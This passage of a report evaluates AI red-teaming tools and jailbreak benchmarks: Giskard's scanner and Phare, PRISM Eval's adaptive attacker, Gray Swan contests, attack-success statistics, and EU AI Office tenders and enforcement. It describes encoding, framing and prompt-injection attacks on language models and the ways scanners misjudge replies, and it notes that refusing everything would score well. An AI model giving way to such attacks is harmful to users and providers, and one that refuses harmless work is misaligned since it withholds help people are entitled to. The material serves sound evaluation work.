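The 17 passes are harder to interpret. Giskard warns that an agent can be unsafe even if a scan finds nothing. If a fault appears in 5% of the kind of conversation the scan tries, the chance that 20 independent scenarios all miss it is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With 100 scenarios, the chance falls below 1%. These odds apply only to faults the generators test for, and more scenarios of the same kind won't reveal others.

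### Variation between runs

Two scans of an unchanged application can give different results. The attacking model may write new scenarios, the application may answer the same message differently, and the judge may change its verdict. Results vary more when samples are small. According to Giskard's *LLM detectors reference*, version 2 used 10 samples by default to test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user assumes.

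A drop from three failures to one in a fresh scan might therefore be luck. Giskard recommends replaying saved scenarios as a routine check on code changes. This removes the variation in the attacks but not in the replies or verdicts. Over time, developers may also fix the saved cases without fixing the weakness behind them.

Giskard's *Generate security tests with LLM Scan* states that version 2's free collection of attacks dates from 2023 and, unlike the paid product, gets no regular updates. A model may do well against old attacks only because its developer has trained it on them.

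### Generated questions and real ones

Questions that a model writes from a document tend to differ from those that customers ask. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx measured how much this matters in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025). They gave GPT-4o a document and asked it for questions and answers, which is the same basic method that Giskard's generator uses, though they didn't test that generator.

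They compared about 100 generated questions with about 100 human ones for each of four document collections. Two collections were public. The other two came from Pegasystems, a software company, and their human questions came from people using its internal chatbots. The generated questions were more specific and technical than the human ones, which were often vague, except in one public collection where the human questions were very precise. The applications did worse on the human questions in all four collections, so testing with generated questions alone would have overstated their performance.

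The researchers then checked whether both sets of questions ranked applications in the same order. They used Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of applications:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Four applications make six pairs, so if five agree, τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. When the applications differed only in how they retrieved documents, the average τ was 0.84 on one measure of answer quality and 0.67 on others. When they differed in the language model that wrote the answers, agreement was much weaker, and some values were negative. The samples were small (four and five applications), but the bank in the example could reasonably use generated questions to decide how many passages its chatbot should retrieve. It should add real customer questions before choosing between two models.

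### How often the judge is wrong

A judge can miss failures and can also flag good replies. Let p be the true share of bad replies, s the share of bad replies that the judge catches and f the share of good replies that it wrongly flags. The reported failure rate is then

r = p × s + (1 − p) × f

If p = 5%, s = 90% and f = 5%, the reported failure rate is about 9%, and just over half of the reported failures are false alarms. This share grows as the application improves, so somebody has to read the failures. The results also depend on the choice of judge. In version 3, the groundedness check uses GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, by default, though users can select a stronger one.

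*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) reports both kinds of error in Giskard's version 2. In one case, a model replied that it was willing to make unethical content, and the scanner passed the reply because a simple text rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal. In another, a model properly refused to explain how to hack a school's computers, but the judge failed the refusal because it didn't include a way to report problems. Giskard has a language model write safety requirements for each application, and that model had invented this one.

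Some of the same researchers, who work at Fujitsu, later measured how much scores depend on the evaluator, the component that decides whether an attack worked. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) studied Garak, a scanner associated with Nvidia. The researchers collected about 23,000 replies from three models to 25 types of attack. Garak's own evaluator, which mostly relies on text rules, and the language model Grok 4.1 each labeled every reply.

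On 22 of the 25 types, the two disagreed about more than 5% of the replies. They disagreed about more than half on six types and about 97% on one. With the same attacks and replies, changing the evaluator could raise or lower a reported score by as much as 33 percentage points. Replacing the unreliable evaluators raised accuracy from 72% to 89%, as judged by a third model, GPT-5.2, whose verdicts the researchers checked against human labels. This supports Giskard's preference for language models over text rules, but about one verdict in nine was still wrong. The exact figures do not apply to Giskard, which uses different attacks and judges.

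### Four scanners compared

Brokman and colleagues compared Giskard with Garak, Microsoft's PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval by running all four on the same four language models, with about 5,000 prompts in total. They labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand to estimate how often the scanners misclassified them. The attack success rate below is the share of jailbreak attempts that each scanner counted as successful.

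| Scanner | Jailbreak prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

GPT-4o looks very safe in Giskard's results but quite unsafe in Garak's. The ranking of the models also changes: GPT-4o was the most resistant in Giskard's results, while Llama 3 was the most resistant in those of the other three scanners. A company that reads "8% of attacks succeeded" in a report learns little from that figure unless it knows which attacks the scanner used.

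Giskard ranked GPT-4o ahead of Llama 3 on only 90 prompts, with seven successful attacks against GPT-4o and nine against Llama 3. The estimated margins of error for its jailbreak scores were between 3 and 13 percentage points, compared with 11 to 17 for Garak and 11 to 14 for CyberSecEval. The researchers concluded that Giskard and PyRIT, which use language models as judges, were the most reliable. PyRIT's margins need some caution because one is 0.01%, which is far less than one reply out of 310 and may be a fraction printed as a percentage.

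The study recommends Garak to teams that test many different products and Giskard to firms with a single product, because Giskard adapts its attacks to the description it is given. The advice is plausible, but the experiment tested only general-purpose models, so it can't show whether tailored attacks find more faults in something like a bank's chatbot. It also used Giskard 2.14.4, which predates the rewrite.

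### Continuous red teaming and guardrails

Giskard sells a platform called the Hub, to which it added a larger scanner in September 2025. Giskard (2025) describes a scan with hundreds of probes, after which customers can turn the successful attacks into tests and keep rerunning them. This process is the core of what the company calls continuous red teaming. According to Giskard's *Release Notes*, version 3.0, from September 2026, has 21 built-in checks and can test systems other than chatbots, and in November 2026 the company added an audit in which attacking agents explore an application, work out its likely risks and attack in several waves. Another product, Guards, is a guardrail that inspects an agent's replies and its use of tools, and can block a response, notify developers or just log the event, according to Tech.eu's *Meet the French startup fixing the guardrail gap holding enterprise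 AI back* (2026). At the launch, Giskard (2026) claimed up to 40% of the requests blocked by generic guardrails are harmless, for example when a customer reports card fraud. This is a seller's figure about competing products, and buyers would need the same figure for Guards to compare them.

### How Phare works

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models from eight developers in English, French and Spanish. The first version of the benchmark had modules on hallucination, bias and harmful content, and Giskard later added one on jailbreaks.

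The hallucination module contains four tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | What counts as a pass | Public samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Answer questions based on news and Wikipedia | The answer matches a reference | 679 |
| Misinformation | Answer questions based on satire | The model does not repeat the joke as fact | 876 |
| Debunking | Respond to myths, pseudoscience and conspiracy theories | The model rejects or doubts the claim, or declines to answer | 580 |
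| Tool use | Turn a user's request into a command for another program | The tool and all the values are right | 698 |

For factuality and misinformation, the team collected articles in each language and had a language model write the questions. People then reviewed every question and removed unclear ones. In the harmful content module, a user speaks happily about something risky, such as eating under 1,000 calories a day, and the model being tested should express concern or suggest something safer.

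Three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) judge most answers by majority vote. Scoring for tool use relies mainly on ordinary code. For most scorers, the team reviewed about 100 verdicts and agreed with 95% to 98% of them. That is accurate enough to distinguish a model that scores 70% from one that scores 95%, but not 97% from 99%.

All three judges were also among the 17 models tested. Gemini 1.5 Pro led Giskard's public leaderboard, the *Phare LLM Benchmark*, in July 2025. A judge may favour answers written in its own style, but its vote alone could not change a result, and the human review suggests that any such effect was small.

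The scoring's treatment of refusals is a more serious weakness. The judges are instructed to count a refusal as a pass for both debunking and harmful content, so a model that declined every question would get full marks on these tests, although it would be useless to customers.

Giskard has published the code and some of the questions, which lets others repeat the work. It also keeps a private set of questions, which are less likely to end up in training data. The main results in the 2025 paper come from the public set.

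### The first results, from 2025

The researchers put the same false claims to 17 models tentatively ("Could it be true that...") and confidently ("I firmly believe that..."). Ten of the models were significantly worse at rejecting the claims when the user sounded sure, with accuracy falling by up to 15%.

Instructions to answer briefly also made eleven models significantly less resistant to misinformation, by up to 20%. A short answer leaves little room to explain that a question rests on a false premise. Since judging models tend to prefer longer answers, the team reviewed 50 verdicts with the instruction and 50 without, and found three errors in each group. The finding on brevity is useful to companies that build chatbots, many of which tell the model to be concise.

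In the tool-use tests, models did worst when the user left out a necessary detail. They often invented the missing value instead of asking for it. Models scored much better on harmful content, from 70% to nearly 100%.

For bias, the researchers asked each model for short stories about a character with one fixed trait, such as a profession or religion, and recorded the other traits that the model added. They measured how strongly two traits went together with Cramér's V:

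V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1)))

Here n is the number of stories, k is the number of possible values of whichever trait has fewer, and χ² measures how far the counts differ from what chance would give. V is 0 when the traits are unrelated and 1 when one fully determines the other. Every model produced strong associations. Some were harmless, such as teenagers having only basic education, but others looked like stereotypes, such as manual workers always being men.

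The module shows each model these associations from its own stories and asks whether they are acceptable or stereotypical. The share that the model accepts is its self-coherency score. Models often rejected their own associations for gender, religion and profession, so they could recognise stereotypes that they still reproduced. But the score is a poor measure of bias, because a model that writes stereotyped stories and approves of them gets a high score.

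### The second version, from December 2025

*Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) covers a larger group of models, including reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Outside the jailbreak module, it mostly reports the results of significance tests and gives few scores.

No new flagship model was significantly more factual than its predecessor from 18 months earlier. The comparisons included GPT-5 with GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Berenstein concludes that progress had hit a ceiling, but the result doesn't support so strong a claim. On 679 questions, two models with accuracy around 80% must differ by about four percentage points for the difference to be significant in a simple test, so the comparisons could have missed smaller improvements.

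Reasoning models were safer on some tests but not others. They were better at debunking explicit false claims and avoiding harmful content, but had no advantage when a question assumed something false, and little or none in tool use or self-coherency. Mistral's reasoning models gave harmful advice more often than its models without reasoning. Reasoning models also tend to be newer, so a change in training could explain their better results. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) also reported mixed results for attacks, which succeeded 42.5% of the time against reasoning models and 45.5% against comparable models without reasoning.

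Self-coherency had hardly improved across model generations, and OpenAI's and Google's models scored poorly. Anthropic's newest models did better, partly because they had stopped calling every association a stereotype, even the harmless ones. That is an improvement in judgement, but it doesn't show that their stories became less biased.

In the second version, models that users rated highly in blind comparisons were generally more factual, but user ratings had almost no connection with whether a model went along with a false premise. Berenstein suggests that users reward models for agreeing with them.

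Models were more reliable in English than in French or Spanish on factuality, misinformation and harmful advice, though the gap was narrowing. The differences on the other tests were small. Part of the gap may come from the benchmark, since its questions on factuality and misinformation use different articles in each language, and French satire might be harder to recognise than American satire. A bank with French customers would learn more by asking its chatbot the same questions in English and French.

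## Measuring how well models resist jailbreaks

Phare's newest module tests resistance to jailbreaks by sending every model the same set of prompts, prepared in advance, as COMPL-AI does with its attack prompts. PRISM Eval built a program that chooses each attempt based on how the model answered the previous ones. The two methods produce different kinds of score, and both are easy to misread.

### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

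A fixed list of attacks is cheap to run and gives every model the same test, but it becomes less useful as developers train their models on published attacks. Stanford AIMS Lab marks one well-known list, HarmBench, as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the strongest models. HarmBench has 400 items on harms such as cybercrime and misinformation. The Stanford results come from a version that makes each harmful request openly, while the original applies 16 attack methods to the requests and uses a different judge. The same model can therefore have two very different HarmBench scores.

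An adaptive test is red teaming with a set goal, such as getting the model to explain something it should refuse to. A person or a program keeps adjusting the attempts until one succeeds or the budget runs out. This can reveal weaknesses nobody had listed, but it costs more and is harder to repeat. Comparisons between models are also less direct, because each model gets different prompts.

The choice of method can change which model looks safest. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models first with single messages and then with conversations of several turns. The two tests ranked the models differently and exposed different failures.

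### PRISM Eval's Behavior Elicitation Tool

PRISM Eval's Behavior Elicitation Tool (BET) searches for inputs that make a model produce a behaviour the user specifies, exploiting the characteristics of that model. According to *Behavior Elicitation Tool*, its entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, BET can test a model alone or a whole application, including its system prompt, document store and output filters. Developers can also run it automatically during training and deployment. The OECD does not vet the tools in its catalogue, and the entry lists no use cases, so it is evidence of what PRISM Eval offers but little evidence of how well BET works.

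Pierre Peigné, the company's chief science officer, presented BET in February 2025 at the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, which develops the Falcon models. In his abstract in TII's *AI Seminar Series* (2025), he claims that BET has a higher attack success rate than other adaptive systems, but gives no figures. He also announces a leaderboard of 39 models, tested on five categories of harm. The measure of robustness is the average number of attempts BET needs to jailbreak a system.

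### Success rates and numbers of attempts

"Attack success rate" can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of harmful behaviours that the attacker obtains at least once. The second figure depends heavily on how many attempts the tester allows.

Suppose each attempt to obtain a behaviour succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so

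chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

E is the expected number of attempts needed for the first success. The attacker always makes one attempt and, with probability 1 − p, fails and is back at the start, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

Take two invented models, A with p = 0.2 and B with p = 0.001.

| Attempts allowed | Chance that A fails | Chance that B fails |
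|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 89% | 1% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| **Expected attempts to first success** | **5** | **1,000** |

A tester who allows 100 attempts per behaviour will report a success rate of about 100% for A and 10% for B. With 10,000 attempts, both rates are about 100% and the models look equally weak. The number of attempts needed for a jailbreak still distinguishes them, because B takes 200 times as many. That difference matters because every attempt uses up the attacker's time or money and gives the provider another chance to notice and close the account.

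A smaller budget would also separate A from B, but no single budget suits every model. With 100 attempts, A is indistinguishable from a model with p = 0.5 because a jailbreak is almost certain to succeed against both. The count can still distinguish them because it has no upper limit.

Real models differ by similar factors. Gray Swan, an American AI security company, runs public contests in which people try to break anonymous models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in the November 2026 contest, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant of 24 models, and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the least resistant. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 333 attempts on average to break the first model and nine to break the second. After 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 95% for the first and almost 100%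 for the second, so this measure hides most of the difference between them.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker using its toolkit would pay to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The cost varied more than a hundredfold between models, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Measuring cost accounts for the difference between a single message and a long conversation, which a count of attempts may treat as equal.

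### Where the simple formula fails

Attempts on a real model are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, and 99% for 100, which is far too high.

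The most likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose 20% of attempts succeed against half of the targets and none succeed against the other half. The average success rate per attempt is 10%, so the formula predicts almost certain success after 100 attempts, but the true figure is 50%. An attacker who learns from failures tends to make the formula underestimate success instead, because later attempts are better than early ones. Testers therefore can't calculate the success rate after many attempts from the rate after a few, and should measure it at several numbers of attempts.

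The average number of attempts needed to jailbreak a model is misleading when some harmful behaviours are much harder to elicit than others. If one takes five attempts and another takes 1,000, the average is about 500, but an attacker who would accept either needs only five. Developers should look at the number for each category of harm, and the lowest may matter most.

The number of attempts needed also varies widely between runs. For model B, about one run in ten would end within 100 attempts and one in twenty would go past 3,000, so a tester needs many runs to get a reliable average. If the budget runs out before a jailbreak succeeds, the tester learns only a lower bound on the number of attempts needed. Even 1,000 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of about 0.3% per attempt.

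Every such figure depends on both the model and the attacker. About 4,500 people sent 5.7 million messages in Gray Swan's November contest, but only 1,179 of those people broke a model. Some of the others may have given up early, though skill presumably also mattered. A better version of BET would lower every model's count even if the models stayed the same, so counts from different tools or years are not comparable. A count can also become outdated within a month if the provider adds a filter.

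Errors by the judging model distort results most for the models that best resist jailbreaks. If the judge wrongly marks one refusal in 200 as a successful jailbreak, model B will appear to give in after about 170 attempts instead of 1,000.

### Phare's jailbreak module

Giskard's jailbreak module has three tasks: encoding jailbreaks, framing jailbreaks and prompt injection. Encoding attacks put the request in a form that safety training may not cover, and framing attacks put it in a context that makes it look legitimate. All the attacks come from open research or other known exploits. The module contains about 3,600 private prompts and 1,000 public ones, according to Giskard's *Methodology*.

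Giskard tells developers about the results before it publishes them, so it withheld the jailbreak scores from its July 2025 leaderboard and planned to release them on 5 July. Berenstein gave a fuller account in December 2025, with the second version of Phare, and reported large differences between developers. Every Anthropic model resisted more than 75% of the attacks. Every Google model except Gemini 3.0 Pro resisted less than 50%, and the lowest score was 27%.

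Sampling error can't explain a gap of that size, because the standard error of a score near 75% is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 prompts. But the gap matters less to a determined attacker, who could break either model quickly. Someone who drew attacks at random from the list would need about four attempts on average to break a model that resists 75% of them, and between one and two to break a model that resists 27%.

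In July 2025, before jailbreak scores counted, the leaderboard ranked Gemini 1.5 Pro first of 17 models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet eleventh. But on jailbreaks alone, Google's older models did far worse than Anthropic's. Buyers worried about misuse and buyers worried about stereotypes therefore need different rankings.

Berenstein found no meaningful correlation between a model's size and its resistance to jailbreaks. Small models sometimes did better than large ones, probably because they could not decode the request or follow an elaborate role-play. Counting these failures as resistance overstates how safe a model is. Giskard could correct for this by checking whether each model can decode a harmless message encoded in the same way, and excluding the attacks it can't decode.

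The December article contradicts itself on encoding attacks. It first reports that less capable models resist them better, and later that more capable models are safer against them. Giskard's *In-depth Analysis*, which covers more than 50 models, supports the first statement. It finds that larger models are generally safer across Phare, but that encoding attacks are the notable exception. It also finds no steady improvement against these attacks from one model generation to the next.

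Reasoning models were better at resisting framing attacks, though newer training could be the cause. *Weakest Link in the Chain* found that they had a small advantage on average, but the results varied widely by type of attack. Attack success rates ranged from about 30 percentage points lower than against comparable models to 32 points higher. A different mix of attacks could easily reverse the overall result.

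By July 2026 Phare covered 71 models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet. Giskard's *Choosing safer LLMs*, an announcement for an online session, reports that the gap between developers was widening, but gives no jailbreak scores for individual models.

### Using a ranking to choose or regulate a model

A low score on known attacks is strong evidence of a problem, because anyone who reads the research can try the same methods, but a high score is much weaker evidence of safety. It doesn't show how the model would respond to a new attack or a persistent attacker. Phare's results are therefore more useful for ruling models out than for choosing between the top two.

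Giskard itself calls picking a model by its leaderboard rank "a gamble" and recommends red teaming the finished agent. This advice serves the company's commercial interest, but it is sound, because a model's score doesn't carry over to the product built on it.

A buyer also needs to know how often a model refuses harmless requests, which neither jailbreak scores nor Phare's debunking score measure. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of whether models still refuse under common attacks. Models score higher if they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

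Success rates and attempt counts also don't measure how serious a jailbreak is. A reply that contains an insult and one that helps someone make a weapon may each count as one success. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, to grade jailbreaks by how much capability they give the attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. The proposed system resembles the scale security teams use to rate software flaws.

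The industry consortium MLCommons tested 39 AI systems with and without jailbreaks but did not name them. None scored better under attack than without it, and none earned a security grade above "Good". These results suggest a weakness across the industry, which is useful for regulators to know, but they don't help buyers choose a system.

A regulator assessing a particular model needs an absolute figure more than a rank, because the best model on a list may still be too easy to misuse. The figure should cover a specific risk and be reported with the attacker's budget and a definition of an attempt. Gray Swan publishes something close to this for requests for help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, the chance that a single attempt would succeed was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Even at Astra's rate, someone who wants such a weapon can try hundreds of times, so the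 regulator would also have to find out how useful the model's answers were when attempts succeeded.

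## Use by regulators and other public bodies

By December 2026, no European regulator was publicly known to have used software from LatticeFlow AI, Giskard or PRISM Eval to test a provider's model, or to have paid any of the three to do the testing. Public bodies have praised, listed and rewarded the firms' tools. The AI Office is the most obvious buyer of such work in Brussels, but its contracts with known winners went to others.

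### How much each kind of recognition means

Official praise and catalogue listings are weak evidence for a tool, because a spokesperson can praise one that nobody at the organisation has run, and a catalogue can use the maker's own description. A prize is better evidence because a jury has compared several entries, though the organisers may never use the winner. Work on standards can shape what the law requires in practice, but companies usually get a seat by applying, without anybody judging their products. A contract is stronger evidence because it commits public money and somebody has to check what it buys. Use in enforcement is the strongest evidence, because a provider facing a fine can challenge the test and the regulator then has to defend it.

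| Evidence, from weak to strong | Clearest case among the three firms |
|---|---|
| Praise | LatticeFlow AI: the Commission's welcome for COMPL-AI, 2024 |
| Catalogue listing | PRISM Eval: the OECD's catalogue |
| Prize | PRISM Eval: the French defence ministry, 2025 |
| Part in standards work | Giskard: membership of AFNOR, the French standards body |
| Contract with a regulator | None known |
| Use in enforcement | None known |

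The table leaves out state-owned companies that test their own AI, such as the Swiss Federal Railways, because they are ordinary customers.

### The Commission's welcome for COMPL-AI

COMPL-AI, the free set of benchmarks based on the AI Act, came out in October 2024. In the press release from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier welcomed it as "a first step in translating the EU AI Act into technical requirements" that would help providers implement the law. He did not say that the Commission had checked the benchmarks against the Act, would use the scores or would accept them from providers.

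The partners suggested that the working groups for the Code of Practice could take COMPL-AI as a starting point, but there is no clear sign that the groups did so, or that any official text has adopted it since. The finished Code sets conditions for a good evaluation and lets providers choose their benchmarks. The Code seems to have influenced COMPL-AI instead, because the partners now plan to extend COMPL-AI to cover it. The harmonised standards are still in development and could include some of COMPL-AI's tests.

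A public body could also use COMPL-AI or Giskard's open-source library without telling anyone, since both are free to download. The lack of a contract therefore doesn't prove that no official has run these tools, but an official who tries one informally doesn't commit an authority to its results.

### A catalogue entry and a defence prize

PRISM Eval's red-teaming tool, BET, is in the OECD catalogue, but an unvetted entry without use cases is no evidence of official use.

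The French defence ministry looked at the tool more closely in a challenge that its innovation agency and cyber defence command organised to find ways of protecting systems that contain AI. More than ten laboratories and companies took part. The jury came from the two organisers, as well as the ministry's AI agency and procurement directorate, so it included people who would know what the armed forces need. *Sécurisation de l'intelligence artificielle* (Ministère des Armées, 2025) announced that the prizes went to PRISM Eval and to CEA-List, a public research institute.

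One winner, PRISM Eval, has a tool that combines elementary attack techniques to test whether a language model will produce dangerous content, reveal sensitive information or let an attacker past its guardrails. The other winner, CEA-List, entered two programs for systems such as image classifiers. PyRAT is a formal verifier like ERAN. PARTICUL learns which parts recur across a set of images and gives new images a confidence score, which helps to detect more visible tampering, such as a sticker on an object.

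The award is the best public evidence that government experts think highly of PRISM Eval's method, but the ministry mentioned no contract and published no test results. It named its own chatbot, GenIAlly, as an example of a system that uses language models, but didn't say that anyone had tested it with BET. The protective tools that would complete the suite were still in development. The ministry may also keep later purchases secret, so it is impossible to tell from public records whether the prize led to any.

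Even a purchase would have had no direct connection with the AI Act, which doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. A defence ministry would buy BET to secure its own systems, as a bank might.

### Giskard's part in standards

According to a project summary in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, Giskard is a member of AFNOR and aims to become the leading European supplier of software that helps organisations prepare for the Act. Giskard received EU support for the project and presumably wrote the summary itself.

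Membership gives a company an indirect way to influence European standards. Members discuss drafts in committees run by a national body such as AFNOR. Each committee agrees on national comments and a vote, which the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, consider alongside those of other countries. Published standards don't normally credit a company for a particular clause, so an outsider would need the committee papers to see whether Giskard proposed anything and whether the final text included it.

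No such effect is traceable. Giskard is a member of AFNOR, but that doesn't mean its staff sit on the AI committee. The robustness standard, which would matter most to the company, is still in development. If it requires something like a scan with generated attacks, Giskard will benefit whether or not it helped write the standard.

### What the AI Office wanted to buy

Testing companies had their clearest chance to work for the regulator in 2025. The EU AI Act Newsletter reported that the AI Office had invited bids for technical assistance on the safety of general-purpose models, with a budget of €9,080,000. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* reported that the money came from the Digital Europe Programme and that bids were due by 25 August 2025.

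The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender is for contractors to help enforce the Act, mainly by assessing the risks that models pose across the Union. The AI Office monitors compliance under Article 89 and can evaluate models under Article 92. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask providers to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability.

The AI Office divided the tender into six lots. Five of them each cover one type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; offensive hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks, which BABL AI says include social disruption and the erosion of democratic processes. The work in these five lots is similar, though its scope varies.

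Contractors first hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. A risk model for a biological attack might break the attack into stages and estimate how much an AI model would have to help at each one to noticeably raise the overall danger. A threshold converts these estimates into a measure evaluators can check, such as a score on a test of laboratory knowledge.

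The contractors then build new evaluation tools and adapt existing public tests to the same framework. The new tools stay private to the Commission, which keeps them out of training data. The contractors write a standard procedure and a reporting template so that assessments of the same risk follow the same steps. They also brief the AI Office regularly on new models, incidents and ways of drawing out a model's abilities.

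Finally, the AI Office can order complex evaluations when it needs them, including red teaming and uplift studies. An uplift study measures how much a model helps people with a task. Suppose 50 people attempt a task with a model and 50 others attempt it with only a web browser. If 15 succeed in the first group and 10 in the second, the uplift is 10 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

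√(0.3 × 0.7/50 + 0.2 × 0.8/50) ≈ 0.086

or almost nine points, so the result could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, the researchers would need about 290 people in each group. They would also have to recruit people with suitable skills and design a task that is realistic without being dangerous. None of this has much in common with running a scanner on a chatbot.

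Lot 6 covers an interface for evaluating agents, including the software, support for cloud computing and a method for running many kinds of benchmarks, especially complex tasks in which a model has to act. Judging by its description, this lot is the closest to what software companies such as LatticeFlow AI and Giskard already sell.

### Who won

| Lot | Subject | Known winners and subcontractors |
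|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN weapons | FAR.AI (leader), SecureBio, SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp |
| 2 | Offensive hacking | Capgemini (leader), Wavestone, LNE |
| 3 | Loss of control | Unconfirmed |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | Leader unconfirmed; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group, with TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford |
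| 6 | Interface for evaluating agents | Unconfirmed |

FAR.AI, an American AI safety nonprofit, announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that it would lead the consortium for the first lot. The consortium will work for three years on threat models, benchmarks and assessments of advanced models. FAR.AI's main partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on governance and risk modelling. The subcontractors include GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for expertise on CBRN threats, and Equistamp for evaluation engineering.

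For its share of the work, SecureBio will fit existing tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's framework and write new ones for threats that current tests miss (SecureBio, 2026). It will also have experts take the tests to provide a human baseline, because a model's score of 60% is hard to interpret on its own but alarming if specialists average 40%.

Capgemini, a French consulting and technology group, leads the consortium for the second lot with Wavestone, another consultancy, and LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory (Capgemini, 2026). They will model the risks of cyberattacks that use AI, develop evaluation tools, design methods for checking compliance and carry out evaluations on demand. *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the consortium aims to standardise adversarial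 testing and the evaluation of offensive skills. Capgemini announced its selection on 5 November 2026, nine months after FAR.AI announced its own and three months after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect.

Technopolis Group, a policy research consultancy, is handling the work on sociotechnical risks. It will produce a risk model, evaluations, a toolkit for checking compliance, and a monitoring system with regular reports. Its partners include TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit. The project started in January and runs to the end of 2028.

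None of the three startups appears among these names, and neither do the German and Swiss firms in the same field. They may still be involved in the tender, because the winners of lots 3 and 6 and the leader of lot 4 are unconfirmed, and a consortium doesn't have to name all its subcontractors. But a small company that had won work from the AI Office would have a strong reason to advertise it.

The sums are modest. If the lots were equal, each would be worth about €1.5 million, or roughly €500,000 a year over three years. An equal split among the six organisations in the first consortium would give each about €84,000 a year. A startup would probably have gained more from being able to name the AI Office as a client than from the income.

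### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate their models, order changes and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Regnier, the spokesperson who had welcomed COMPL-AI, told journalists in September that the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases.

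The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff just before these powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). In *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), McNeil reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people, which may be a count of new posts across several teams. Eight think tanks asked the Commission to increase the unit's staff to 160 by 2030. In *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), AI Founders expects enforcement to be selective until then and to depend largely on complaints.

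The Commission sent its first formal requests for information by letter, as Euractiv first reported on 26 August 2026 in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that the requests had gone to some developers of the most advanced models, but didn't name the developers. The Commission asked how they protect their models from theft by people or AI, how they monitor use after release, how much access they give external evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside. It sent separate questions on copyright to more than 30 companies.

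The EU's AI Office first requested information from providers of general-purpose AI models on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires adversarial testing. Providers must answer. If one doesn't, the Commission can send a second request, after which the provider risks a fine.

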